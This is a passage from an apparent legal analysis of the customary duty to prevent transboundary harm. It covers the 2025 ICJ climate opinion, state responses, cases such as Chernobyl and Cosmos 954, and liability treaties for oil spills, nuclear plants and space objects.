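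Treating procedure separately has some merit, because it lets a court find against a state even when the scientific evidence is inconclusive. Whether a government sent a notification before it issued a permit can mostly be settled by checking dates, whereas in the *Trail Smelter* case it took almost fifteen years to establish what damage the smoke had done. But the penalty in *Pulp Mills* was so light that a government set on building a mill might accept it and build anyway.

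The 2025 opinion answers most of Brunnée's objection. The Court wrote that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not", and that states exercise due diligence through both procedure and substance. A failure to assess a risk could therefore itself breach the duty to prevent harm. But the Court also repeated that states may have to answer separately for procedural and substantive obligations, so it has not fully abandoned its old approach. Uruguay might lose more of the argument today, but it probably would not have to pay compensation, because that still requires damage.

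### What changed in 2025

Almost all the governments that took part in the climate proceedings accepted that the duty to prevent harm exists, but they disagreed about its reach. Some argued that it covers only direct harm from one state to another, like the smoke at Trail, and that climate change is different because everyone contributes to it and the effects build up worldwide. The Court rejected this argument, relying on its 1996 statement about areas beyond national control.

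That sentence shows that the duty is not only about neighbours, but it is weaker evidence that the duty covers harm made up of countless small contributions. For that the Court needed a further argument, taken partly from the Law of the Sea Tribunal. Activities that are insignificant in isolation can be significant together, so states must assess their cumulative effects, and each state must act even if nobody can identify its exact share. Otherwise every state could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and the duty would fail where the harm is greatest. The Court called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" because scientists have established the danger so firmly.

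It paired this with a duty to co-operate, since uncoordinated efforts might achieve little. States must make good-faith efforts towards some form of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. A state's full compliance with the climate treaties suggests that it is substantially meeting its customary duties. A state outside the treaties still has those duties, and it bears the full burden of showing that its policies satisfy them unless it co-operates in an equivalent way. Foster gives the example of the United States, which remains bound by customary law after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect.

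Causation was harder. The Court neither accepted some governments' argument that nobody could ever trace a particular loss to a particular state's emissions nor presumed the connection, as others wanted. It held that a claimant can establish a breach without proving any damage. The wrongful act is the failure to take proper care, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels without due diligence, and not the emission itself. To get compensation, a claimant must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between that failure and its loss. It has to connect the event to climate change, which scientists can often do, and then connect some part of the damage to the state it is suing.

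A made-up example shows how small the sums could be. An island suffers $1 billion of storm damage, and scientists attribute $200 million of it to climate change. The state it is suing produced 2% of the world's emissions over the relevant period, and would have produced three quarters as much with due diligence. If damage is proportional to emissions, that state's emissions caused $4 million of the damage. But only a quarter of those emissions resulted from the breach, so the state would arguably owe $1 million. The Court offered no such calculation, but it said that an injured state may pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing the others, and that in exceptional cases judges may award a round sum within the range that the evidence supports.

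The third change is in who may complain. In Trail, the United States could complain because the damage was on American soil. In 2025 the Court held that states owe their duties to protect the climate to all other states (*erga omnes*). A landlocked country could therefore demand that a large emitter stop its breach and compensate Tuvalu, although it could not claim money for itself. Brunnée notes in Völkerrechtsblog that the Court had never before said this about preventing environmental harm outside national jurisdiction.

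A month later the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution titled *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). It covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, which belong to no state and fall outside the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. The resolution sets out much the same duties as the articles. It counts a low probability of disastrous impacts, including long-term ones, as a risk, and calls for an assessment before a state permits an activity that may plausibly do harm. Since these areas have no neighbour to warn, a state that learns of a risk must notify all other states and, as far as possible, the public. Any state may respond if another breaches these duties.

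The resolution is not legally binding. Brunnée was one of its two rapporteurs, so it does not independently confirm her reading of the climate opinion.

### How governments responded

Customary law rests partly on what states accept as law, so their reactions to the opinion are legal as well as political evidence. On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the opinion. The eight were Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition* reported that several large emitters, including China, Canada and Australia, voted in favour.

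In its resolution *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), the UN General Assembly called on all states to comply with the obligations the Court had identified, including the stringent standard of due diligence. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on ways to advance compliance, but "without implying any determination of responsibility". The campaign group Climate Rights International complained in *UN* (2026) that this wording rules out any assessment of whether particular states comply.

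The American delegate told the Assembly that the Court was "legally wrong" to find a duty to prevent harm to the global climate as a whole, and that such a duty would interfere with each state's right to manage its own energy policy, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). The United States holds that climate obligations come only from the climate treaties. Saudi Arabia took a similar position. The United States had also pressed Vanuatu, which led the campaign for the resolution, to withdraw it, according to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026).

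Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) treats the resolution as states affirming what they believe the law requires of them. That reading needs some care, because the United Kingdom voted in favour even though its deputy ambassador, Archie Young, wrote in *The UK’s explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution* that it still had reservations about applying customary law to the climate. The British position on that point is close to the American one, though the United States voted against the resolution. Suriname, a co-sponsor, told the Assembly that it would keep developing its oil and gas, according to UN Transcripts.

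The abstentions are also hard to interpret. Ethiopia said that it valued the opinion but feared new burdens on countries that have contributed almost nothing to climate change. The vote is fairly strong evidence that most governments accept extending the duty to the climate, but weaker evidence that they think it obliges them to change their energy policies. The older duty towards neighbouring states is more secure, since even the United States objected only to extending it.

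### Who can be taken to court

A duty owed to all states (*erga omnes*) does not by itself give a court jurisdiction to enforce it. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the International Court of Justice held that the *erga omnes* character of a rule is separate from consent to jurisdiction. It declined to rule because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented. Argentina could sue Uruguay over the pulp mills only because their 1975 river treaty let either side go to the Court. The Court could hear the dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua because both had joined a regional treaty on settling disputes.

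The judgments therefore come from an unusual sample of states, mostly neighbours that share a river and had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Even among these states, the Court found no breach of the substantive duty to prevent environmental harm in *Pulp Mills* or the 2015 cases. Winning does not guarantee payment either. Albania owed Britain about £844,000 after the Corfu Channel case, and the two governments settled the debt only in the 1990s.

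Advisory opinions do not require states' consent, but only because they are not binding, a point the United States and Israel both made in the Assembly. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2025) nonetheless describes them as highly persuasive, with influence on governments and on tribunals that hear disputes.

National courts may matter more, because a government usually cannot refuse to appear before its own judges. Internazionale reports that some have already cited the climate opinion, including in a ruling that the Dutch government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. But those islanders were suing their own state. In most countries, a foreign government bringing the same claim would face the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state.

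## What governments have done after cross-border disasters

Most of the states in the Court's environmental cases had agreed in advance to let it judge them. After a disaster, the states involved usually have no such agreement, and the injured government has to decide whether to complain at all.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a botched experiment blew the roof off a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* reports that two days later a worker set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant, and Sweden then found high readings at monitoring stations across the country. Governments abroad restricted the sale of milk and vegetables, and the European Community stopped importing fresh food from Eastern Europe. Italian farmers estimated their losses at $3.3 million a day. The West German government thought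 the country's damage might run into billions.

The case against the Soviet Union looked strong. It owned the plant, so nobody had to argue about whether it was responsible for a private company. The reactor had no containment structure, and the operators had switched off the emergency cooling system against Soviet safety rules. Malone considered the Soviet Union "certainly responsible" under international law but thought enforcement virtually impossible. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, experts saw important differences between Chernobyl and earlier cases such as Trail and Corfu, but thought Moscow might still pay something to improve its image.

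The Soviet Union paid nothing for the damage Chernobyl caused abroad, and no state brought a formal claim against it. West Germany demanded payment because its own law required it to compensate its farmers. Swedish officials considered suing but thought they probably couldn't. Private individuals were more willing to go to court, and one Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union in an Italian court for $730.

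Britain's reasoning is unusually well documented. On 10 July 1986 it formally reserved its right to claim, and a minister said in a written answer that the government would assess the damage before deciding whether to do so (UK Parliament, 1986). The Prime Minister later confirmed that Britain had received no compensation and noted that the Soviet Union had not joined the nuclear liability conventions (UK Parliament, 1991). After the Soviet Union broke up, a Foreign Office minister said the government had thought it "unrealistic" to expect Moscow to honour a claim (UK Parliament, *Chernobyl explosion compensation*). Britain compensated its own farmers instead. Farmers in Wales alone had received more than £8.9 million by 1998 (Brady, 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*), and some restrictions on British sheep lasted until 2012.

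Governments did respond to the Chernobyl accident in other ways. Within five months they had adopted a treaty that requires states to give early warning of nuclear accidents. From 1997, Western governments used a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development to pay much of the cost of enclosing the wrecked reactor, so some of the injured states paid to contain the hazard.

Xue (2003), in *Transboundary Damage in International Law*, found that state practice after Chernobyl did not support some lawyers' earlier argument that states are strictly liable for all transboundary damage. The Soviet Union may still have been liable if it breached its duty of due diligence, but no government tested that argument either.

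### Seven other cases

| Case | What crossed the border | Who was harmed | What the injured side asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, 1954 | Radioactive ash | 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died | Compensation for Japan | The United States paid $2 million without accepting liability |
| French atmospheric nuclear tests in Polynesia, 1966–74 | Radioactive fallout | People across the South Pacific, in small doses | Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop the tests | France ignored the Court, then moved its tests underground |
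| Sandoz chemical warehouse fire near Basel, 1986 | Pesticides in the Rhine | Wildlife and users of drinking water in France, West Germany and the Netherlands | Compensation, mainly from the company | Sandoz paid, and the Rhine states agreed to cut pollution |
| Colombian spraying of coca fields, from 2000 | Herbicide | Farmers in northern Ecuador, by Ecuador's account | Ecuador sued at the Court in 2008 | The two states settled in 2013 |
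| Indonesian forest and peat fires, severe in 1997, 2013 and 2015 | Smoke | People in Singapore and Malaysia | No legal claim against Indonesia | Singapore passed a law against the companies responsible |
| Release of treated water from Fukushima, from 2023 | Water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen | Nobody, as far as monitoring shows | No legal claim, but protests from China and others | China banned Japanese seafood |
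| COVID-19, from 2020 | A virus | People in nearly every country | No claim between states, but lawsuits in American courts | Missouri won about $24 billion against China by default |

*Pollution* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026) recounts that the Bikini cloud reached the boat outside the danger area the United States had announced, because the explosion was more than twice as large as scientists had predicted and the weather changed. The United States paid *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour, without admitting a legal debt. Such payments are hard to interpret, because the United States acted as if it owed something but took care that nobody could later cite the payment as proof that it did.

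France also changed its behaviour without conceding that its tests were unlawful. In June 1973 the Court ordered it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia or New Zealand while the cases were pending. France, which denied that the Court had jurisdiction, tested that summer and again the next. During 1974 French leaders said publicly that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. The Court held that these statements bound France and left nothing to decide, so it never ruled on whether the fallout was unlawful. France kept its promise, which was much easier to do because it could by then test underground.

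Ecuador probably got the most out of its claim. In September 2013, three weeks before the hearings were due to start, Colombia agreed to pay $15 million and keep its spraying aircraft out of a strip along the border, at first ten kilometres wide. A joint commission would check for drifting herbicide, and the strip could narrow if none crossed the border. This looks much like the Trail settlement, which also combined payment for past damage with monitored limits on future pollution. The approaching hearings must have helped, but relations between the two countries had also improved since 2008, when Colombian forces bombed a rebel camp inside Ecuador.

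In two of the cases, the pressure was on companies. After the Sandoz fire, Swiss authorities were slow to warn the countries downstream. The delay might have supported a claim against Switzerland, but the company paid and the governments turned to cleaning up the river together. Singapore's Transboundary Haze Pollution Act of 2014 applies to companies whose conduct abroad causes haze in Singapore, with fines of up to S$100,000 a day and S$2 million in total. It also eases the problem of proof that took up much of the Trail arbitration. If satellite images and wind data connect a fire to haze in Singapore, the law presumes that the fire caused the haze unless the company proves otherwise.

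Singapore can pass a law of this kind without Indonesia's consent, but it needs Indonesia's help to enforce it, since the land records, witnesses and most of the company directors are there. After the 2015 fires, Singapore served notices on several companies and obtained a warrant against a director who failed to attend an interview. Indonesia protested. By 2023, Singapore had not convicted anyone under the Act.

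The Fukushima release differs from the others because the plan was public years in advance and the expected harm was tiny. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in July 2023 that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. China, South Korea and Japan are all parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one party take another to arbitration over marine pollution without its further consent. South Korea's president told officials in 2021 to consider a case, but none followed. China relied on its ban on Japanese seafood, which it eased in June 2025 and reimposed that November during a dispute over Taiwan. The timing suggests that the ban was more about politics than radiation.

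Of these cases, the pandemic is the least like pollution and perhaps the most like harm from software, because the virus copies itself after crossing a border and people still dispute where it came from. In *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, Miller argues that the duty to prevent harm is not confined to the environment and would cover the pandemic if regulatory failure in China caused it, though he does not try to establish that it did. He thinks any compensation should be reduced where the injured states' own failures made the damage worse, which would greatly reduce most countries' claims. He also cites other lawyers who doubt both that China is liable and that suing it is practical.

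No government has brought such a claim. Missouri's March 2025 judgment against China concerns the hoarding of protective equipment and rests on American law. China did not take part in the case and rejects the judgment, and Missouri had not collected by the end of 2025. In December 2025, Missouri disclosed that Wuhan's city government and two Chinese research bodies had sued it in a Wuhan court for about $50 billion.

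### Why injured states hold back

One reason is that a claimant invites claims against itself, as Wuhan's lawsuit illustrates. In June 1986 Britain's agriculture minister said the government was considering a claim over Chernobyl. Malone cites a press report that the government hesitated because Scandinavian countries might use the precedent to claim for acid rain, much of which came from British power stations. Australia had hosted British atmospheric nuclear tests in the 1950s before it complained about French ones. China's Qinshan nuclear plant has released several times as much tritium in a year as Japan's annual limit for Fukushima.

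Britain's official explanation was instead that the Soviet Union would not have paid. Both explanations may be true. A government that expects no payment may think the rule has no force against a superpower. But if Britain feared setting a precedent, it must have thought that other states could use the rule successfully against it. In that case, its failure to claim is weak evidence against the rule and might even slightly support it.

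The difficulty of proof and the cost of litigation can also deter governments from bringing claims. Suttenberg (2016) imagines a German claim against France for clean-up costs and concludes that Germany should win, but only after years of complicated proceedings. When the loss is a few million pounds' worth of sheep, a government may reasonably prefer to compensate its own farmers rather than sue. Farmers who sue for themselves also face obstacles, because, as Xue explains, private claimants run into disputes over jurisdiction, evidence, the choice of law and the enforcement of foreign judgments.

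Whether a state sued seems to depend a good deal on whether a court was available. Australia, New Zealand and Ecuador each had an older agreement that, in their view, gave the Court jurisdiction, and theirs are the only claims on the list that one state took to an international court. Britain had no such agreement with the Soviet Union. Japan's neighbours had a tribunal available but did not use it, probably because they would have lost, since the duty covers only significant harm. An injured state may therefore stay silent whether or not it has a good claim.

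Finally, governments usually want other things from the polluting country. Singapore trades heavily with Indonesia, and some of the plantation companies in Indonesia have Singaporean or Malaysian owners. In 1986 Western Europe also wanted Moscow to share information about its other reactors, and a lawsuit was unlikely to help them get it.

### Does the duty exist in conduct or only in words?

Customary international law is supposed to reflect what states actually do. In *Customary (And Not So Customary) International Environmental Law*, Bodansky (1995) thought that a Martian who watched states without listening to them could not work out that they have a duty to prevent transboundary pollution. He wrote that such pollution seems "much more the rule than the exception", and that a government lawyer who relied on the duty to predict what another state would do would be guilty of malpractice.

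Bodansky's explanation is that lawyers cite the Trail award, the Stockholm Declaration, UN resolutions and one another, and seldom survey how states behave. When the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, declared that states have a customary duty to notify their neighbours of risks, it cited seven examples. Three came from treaties, and nobody could show that the governments in the other four had acted out of legal obligation. He therefore calls the duty "declarative" law, a standard that states use to justify themselves and criticise others.

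Bodansky examined whether the legal status of the rule against transboundary harm affects how well it works. Its status matters very much when a court enforces the rule, but few environmental disputes reached courts. States can also obey the rule voluntarily, but Bodansky doubted that it influenced them much, because a word like "significant" lets a government do roughly what it likes and still claim to comply. Finally, states can use the rule in bargaining, as he thought the United States and Canada arguably did before their 1991 agreement on acid rain. He argued that the rule works equally well in bargaining whether or not it is formally law.

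Surveys cited in *The Myth and Reality of Transboundary Environmental Impact Assessment* (Knox, 2002) fit poorly with the usual account that states assess cross-border effects because customary law forbids cross-border harm. Four of twenty African countries with impact assessment laws had provisions on effects abroad, as did two of the seven central and eastern European countries that had such laws by 1993. The other laws did not usually exclude foreign effects, so officials could still have considered them, but few legislatures seem to have thought that custom required it.

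The American law professor Thomas Merrill suggested in the 1990s that states apply to their neighbours only the standards they apply at home. Two cases fit this view. Missouri lost its case against Illinois partly because it was putting sewage into the same river, and the Soviet government was as slow to tell its own citizens about Chernobyl as it was to tell Sweden. If Merrill is right, a foreign victim can expect about as much protection as a local one, so the level of protection depends on how well the country causing the harm regulates itself. Courts describe a more demanding rule, under which a state cannot use the weakness of its own laws as an excuse.

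Defenders of the duty reply that polluting states rarely deny it. These states dispute the facts, the cause or, as France did, the court's jurisdiction, or they pay without admitting anything. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that conduct contrary to a rule generally counts as a breach of it, and that a state that defends itself by claiming an exception tends to confirm the rule. An injured state's silence does not amount to permission either. Miller notes that states may choose whether to assert their legal interests. Britain expressly reserved its right in 1986, which would have made little sense if it thought it had no such right.

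Another reply can draw on Criddle and Fox-Decent, who argue that due diligence obliges states to co-operate with the neighbours they put at risk, and that Canada met this standard when it went to arbitration over Trail. They can point to a good deal of such co-operation, including the 1991 Espoo Convention, which obliges its parties to assess cross-border effects and consult the countries concerned.

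This weakens Bodansky's point about pollution crossing nearly every border, since much of that pollution is insignificant or compatible with due diligence. It does not resolve his complaint that the rule is vague. If almost any conduct can pass for reasonable care, compliance is easy and means little. The procedural duties are easier to check, and states' early record of following them was poor. That record has probably improved since Bodansky and Knox wrote. But much of the improvement came through treaties, and an assessment that a state carries out because a treaty requires it is not clear evidence of customary law.

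The Colombian settlement partly supports both sides. The duty gave Ecuador something to demand and probably shaped the terms, as the defenders would expect. But Colombia settled just before a hearing in a court whose ruling could bind it, and Bodansky had said legal status matters when a court is available.

### Cases that leave no record

Bodansky admitted that he knew of no systematic study of how often states cause or prevent cross-border harm. When he once had to report on how the United States dealt with foreign ships that polluted its coastal waters, he found the records surprisingly hard to get, even for one well-documented country. So both sides argue from a handful of famous cases.

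Those cases are a skewed sample. They come to notice because something went badly wrong, so they include many failures of prevention and few successes. They also provide more evidence about how victims responded than about how polluters behaved. For example, whether Britain sued over Chernobyl doesn't show whether the Soviet Union met its duty to prevent harm when it ran its reactors before the accident. The cases show only that a powerful state can cause enormous damage abroad and pay nothing, and that a smaller state with access to a court can sometimes get money and limits on future conduct.

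The omissions bias the record in both directions. Slow pollution that never produces a crisis may do more damage than a chemical fire and still lead to no claim, which would make states look better behaved than they are. But if a ministry moves a planned factory further from the border after the neighbouring government privately raises concerns, there is no disaster and probably no public record that the rule had any effect.

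## Liability treaties: who pays, how much and under what conditions

Governments can avoid many of the obstacles to claims after a disaster by agreeing beforehand who will pay. They have done so for oil tankers, nuclear plants and objects launched into space, and a company usually pays first.

### How a treaty divides the bill

Suppose a tanker breaks up and its oil reaches another country's beaches. Under strict liability, the hotel owners there only have to show that the tanker's oil caused their losses. They do not have to prove carelessness, which would be hard because most of the evidence is on the wreck or with the crew.

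The treaty also has to specify who pays. States rarely go bankrupt, but a victim usually cannot sue a foreign state without its consent. Companies are easier to sue, so most treaties make the operator pay (the owner, in the case of a ship). They also channel liability, which means the operator is liable for all the damage even if someone else, such as a ship's pilot, made the mistake. Victims then know whom to sue, and only one party has to buy insurance. The pilot faces less risk of liability, although the owner may be able to recover money from others afterwards.

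A shipowner whose only valuable asset was the ship that sank may be unable to pay for the damage, so the treaties make insurance compulsory. Insurers want to know the most they could lose, which is the main argument for a cap on liability. Victims bear any loss above the cap unless there is a pooled fund, to which a whole industry or a group of states contributes. A pooled fund can pay even when nobody can find the polluter, but careful and careless companies contribute at the same rate, so it does little to encourage care.

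| | Oil tankers | Nuclear plants (Paris and Brussels conventions) | Space objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Shipowner, then oil importers | Plant operator, then states | Launching state |
| Must victims prove fault? | No | No | Not for damage on the ground |
| Money available per accident | About $270 million, or $1 billion in some states | At least €1.5 billion | No limit |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes | No |
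| Where victims claim | Courts where the damage occurred | Usually courts where the accident occurred | Through their government |

### Oil spills

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and left oil on British and French beaches. Governments responded with two treaties, which they replaced with new versions in 1992. The IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) describes the 1992 versions. The IOPC Funds are the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims when the shipowner's money is not enough.

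The shipowner is strictly liable, with a few exceptions such as damage from an act of war. The cap depends on the ship's size, and an owner loses its protection only by causing the damage deliberately or recklessly. For a ship of 100,000 gross tonnage, it is 4.51 million special drawing rights plus 631 for each unit of tonnage above 5,000. That makes about 64.5 million, or $86 million at the exchange rate of March 2025. (Special drawing rights are the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.)

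If this ship does $500 million of damage, the owner's insurer pays $86 million and the main fund adds $184 million, reaching the combined limit of about $270 million. In a country that has joined the Supplementary Fund, that fund pays the remaining $230 million. Elsewhere, victims get about 54 cents for every dollar lost.

A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil must have a certificate of insurance on board to enter or leave a port in any member state, even if it is registered in a state that has never joined. An owner who moves a tanker's registration to a non-member state therefore still needs the insurance to deliver oil to most of the world's refineries. Victims can sue the insurer directly in their own country's courts, without a foreign government's consent.

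Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into the main fund. The levies for 2024 were about 4.2 pence a tonne, so a refinery receiving 10 million tonnes would have paid roughly £420,000. Governments are not responsible for these payments unless they volunteer. This must have made joining easier, and IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 member states. The United States and mainland China are outside the fund but have their own schemes.

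The IOPC Funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents since 1978, which is good evidence that they get money to victims. It is weaker evidence about harm that crosses borders, because many spills affect only one country. For example, the *Princess Empress*, a Philippine ship that sank in Philippine waters in 2023, led to almost 41,000 claims. But a spill in Singapore the next year reached Malaysia, where 137 fishers claimed compensation.

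The *Gulfstream* was a harder test because the barge had no insurer and no known flag, and investigators still could not establish who owned it. It capsized off Tobago in February 2024, and its oil also reached Bonaire. By the end of 2025 the main fund had nevertheless paid victims about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million). The polluter has so far paid nothing. The Funds' director has warned about the growing "dark fleet" of unsafe and uninsured ships, whose owners have found ways to trade without the certificates.

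Tanker spills have become much rarer since the 1970s, but double hulls and stricter inspections arrived in the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to liability.

### Nuclear plants

Western European states agreed the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960 and added public money through the Brussels Convention in 1963. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) explains the current rules. Liability is strict and falls only on the operator, which must have insurance or other financial security for at least €700 million. The state where the plant stands then adds up to €500 million, and the parties to the Brussels Convention jointly add up to €300 million.

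A nuclear operator's minimum liability used to be about €6 million. Governments agreed to raise it in 2004, but the change took effect only in January 2022, partly because an EU rule required its members to ratify together and partly because insurers were reluctant to cover environmental restoration or injury claims made up to thirty years after an accident. In Britain, the insurance available to a nuclear operator grew from about €200 million to €1.2 billion over the period, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation*. Most countries still had to find security other than insurance for the late injury claims.

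These two conventions covered 105 of the world's 442 operating reactors in 2021, and other nuclear liability treaties cover some of the rest. None of these treaties has yet been applied to a major accident. The Soviet Union did not belong to any of them at the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, nor did Japan at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011.

### A satellite in northern Canada

The 1972 Space Liability Convention is the main exception to the practice of making companies pay. It makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground, with no cap. Governments carried out nearly all launches at the time, so there were few others to hold liable.

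On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. Canada's statement of claim is in the space law collection of JAXA, the Japanese space agency, under *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The search and clean-up cost C$13.97 million, of which Canada claimed C$6.04 million. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and asked for no interest.

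In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half the claim and about 21% of the total cost. It did not expressly accept liability.

The convention's definition of damage weakened Canada's legal case. It covers death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, but the debris had landed mostly on empty land. Canada argued that contamination was damage to property and that it had a duty to prevent further harm by cleaning up. The two governments may have settled for half the amount claimed because of doubt about this argument, or simply because both wanted to end the dispute.

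The Soviet Union paid nothing for Chernobyl, eight years after its satellite fell on Canada. The comparison suggests that the space treaty made a difference, since it removed any argument about fault. But the C$3 million paid for the satellite was also a trivial sum for a superpower, and the likely claims over Chernobyl were not. Canada had also argued that absolute liability for such dangerous activities was already a general principle of law, but state practice after Chernobyl did not support this.

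### Putting a price on a wetland

In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice awarded money for environmental damage for the first time. Nicaragua had sent troops into a Costa Rican wetland and dug channels, felling almost 300 trees and clearing 6.19 hectares. Because this was trespass, the Court did not have to decide whether Nicaragua had taken reasonable care. But it would have faced the same question of what a damaged wetland is worth if the harm had come from across the border.

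Costa Rica claimed $2.88 million for environmental damage. It put a price on the services the land had provided, such as timber, habitat and flood protection, taking many of the prices from studies of ecosystems elsewhere, including in Mexico, Thailand and the Philippines. It assumed that recovery would take fifty years and discounted the losses at 4% a year. The largest part of the claim was for carbon storage and air quality, valued at $14,982 a hectare, or about $92,700 in the first year. Repeated over fifty years and discounted, that loss comes to about $2 million. Nicaragua objected that the price per hectare represented all the carbon stored there, which can enter the atmosphere only once.

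Nicaragua based its own estimate on the cost of protecting a similar area until the damaged one recovered. Costa Rica pays landowners the equivalent of $309 a hectare each year to conserve habitat. For 6.19 hectares, this is about $1,913 a year, and twenty years of payments, discounted at 4%, come to $27,034. Allowing for a slower recovery raised Nicaragua's estimate to $34,987.

The Court accepted neither figure. It doubted Costa Rica's fifty-year period and found no proof of lost flood protection or greater erosion. It also thought that a payment to persuade a landowner to conserve habitat need not equal the habitat's value. It started instead from Nicaragua's alternative estimate of $84,296, which used a corrected version of Costa Rica's method. The Court found that this estimate undervalued biodiversity, raw materials and the carbon the trees would have continued to absorb. It raised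 the figure to $120,000 without showing how it had calculated the increase, and added $2,708 for restoration. Costa Rica received about 4% of its environmental claim.

The whole award was $378,890.59, including the costs of monitoring flights, a dyke and other items. Nicaragua paid it on 8 March 2018, more than three weeks before the deadline, according to ESCR-Net, a human rights network. Nicaragua had disobeyed an interim order in 2013 by digging new channels in the same wetland, so its prompt payment is encouraging, though the sum was small.

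The oil treaties avoid most of this difficulty by covering only lost income and reasonable restoration work. A fisherman can prove his losses with accounts and a council with clean-up bills, but no comparable record puts a monetary value on lost biodiversity. The restriction makes claims easier to settle but leaves some real damage uncompensated.

### Why the 2006 principles look to operators

The International Law Commission spent almost thirty years on liability for harm from lawful activities before it adopted its principles in 2006. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the final stage of the work, recounts the arguments in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. An earlier proposal relied on strict liability for states. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful, so the state had done nothing wrong.

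Developing countries also objected that they often knew little about the risks in plants that multinational companies ran on their territory. They cited Bhopal in India, where gas escaped in 1984 from a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Julio Barbosa, who was then leading the work, came to propose that the operator should pay regardless of fault, while the state should answer only for failing in its own due diligence.

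The 2006 principles keep to that division. They define the operator as whoever was in command or control of the activity when the incident occurred. Under the principles, states should require operators to carry insurance, encourage industry funds where appropriate, and ensure that extra money is available if these measures fall short.

Governments thus recommended a rule under which someone else usually pays, which would naturally appeal to them. The rule also helps victims, who can sue a company without the diplomatic obstacles that stopped the Chernobyl claims. But it limits what we can learn from the oil treaties about whether states will accept liability themselves. The states that joined agreed to regulate an industry and open their courts to claims against it, but they accepted very little liability of their own.

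### Treaties that few states joined

The Lugano Convention of 1993 would have made operators strictly liable, with no general cap, for damage from a wide range of dangerous activities, including chemical plants and waste sites. It needed three ratifications to enter into force, but by the early 2020s nine states had signed it and none had ratified it. The 1999 Basel protocol on shipments of hazardous waste had about a dozen of the twenty ratifications it needed. The 2003 Kiev protocol, on industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes, had one of the sixteen it needed. That one came from Hungary, where a river had carried cyanide from a Romanian mine three years before governments adopted the protocol.

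The common explanation for the success of the oil treaties is that tankers are insurable, the damage is fairly easy to price, and the ships need access to ports. Lugano fits this well, since insurers would have found its broad scope and unlimited liability hard to cover. Kiev is more revealing because it included caps and compulsory insurance, but a factory does not need the downstream country's permission to operate, so that country cannot demand proof of insurance as a port can. The upstream state would also take on costs mainly for its neighbour's benefit, whereas almost any coastal state can imagine itself as the victim of an oil spill.

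A treaty on hazardous cargoes suggests that even these advantages may not be enough. Governments adopted it in 1996 on the model of the oil regime, with strict liability, insurance certificates and a fund that cargo importers pay into. The Malta Independent's *Malta and the HNS Convention* (2026) attributes the treaty's long delay to problems with reporting cargo and collecting levies, especially on liquefied natural gas. Governments revised the treaty in 2010, and it will enter into force on 29 November 2027, according to IMO (2026), the UN's shipping agency. The first states to join a pooled fund also risk paying a large share of the early claims. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden therefore ratified together, as the IOPC Funds had expected, so that more importers would share the cost from the start.

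### When the damage exceeds the fund

Belarus estimated its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over thirty years. A government has reasons to estimate high in such a case, but even a tenth of that sum would be many times the €1.5 billion that the Paris and Brussels conventions now guarantee.

Better figures exist for Fukushima. Guavanews' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) estimates the accident's total cost at about ¥23.4 trillion. At ¥175 to the euro, this is some €134 billion, nearly ninety times the guaranteed amount. The total covers decommissioning and clean-up as well as payments to victims, so not all of it is liability. Compensation alone should reach ¥13.67 trillion, according to Japan IR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026), which summarises a plan by TEPCO, the plant's owner.

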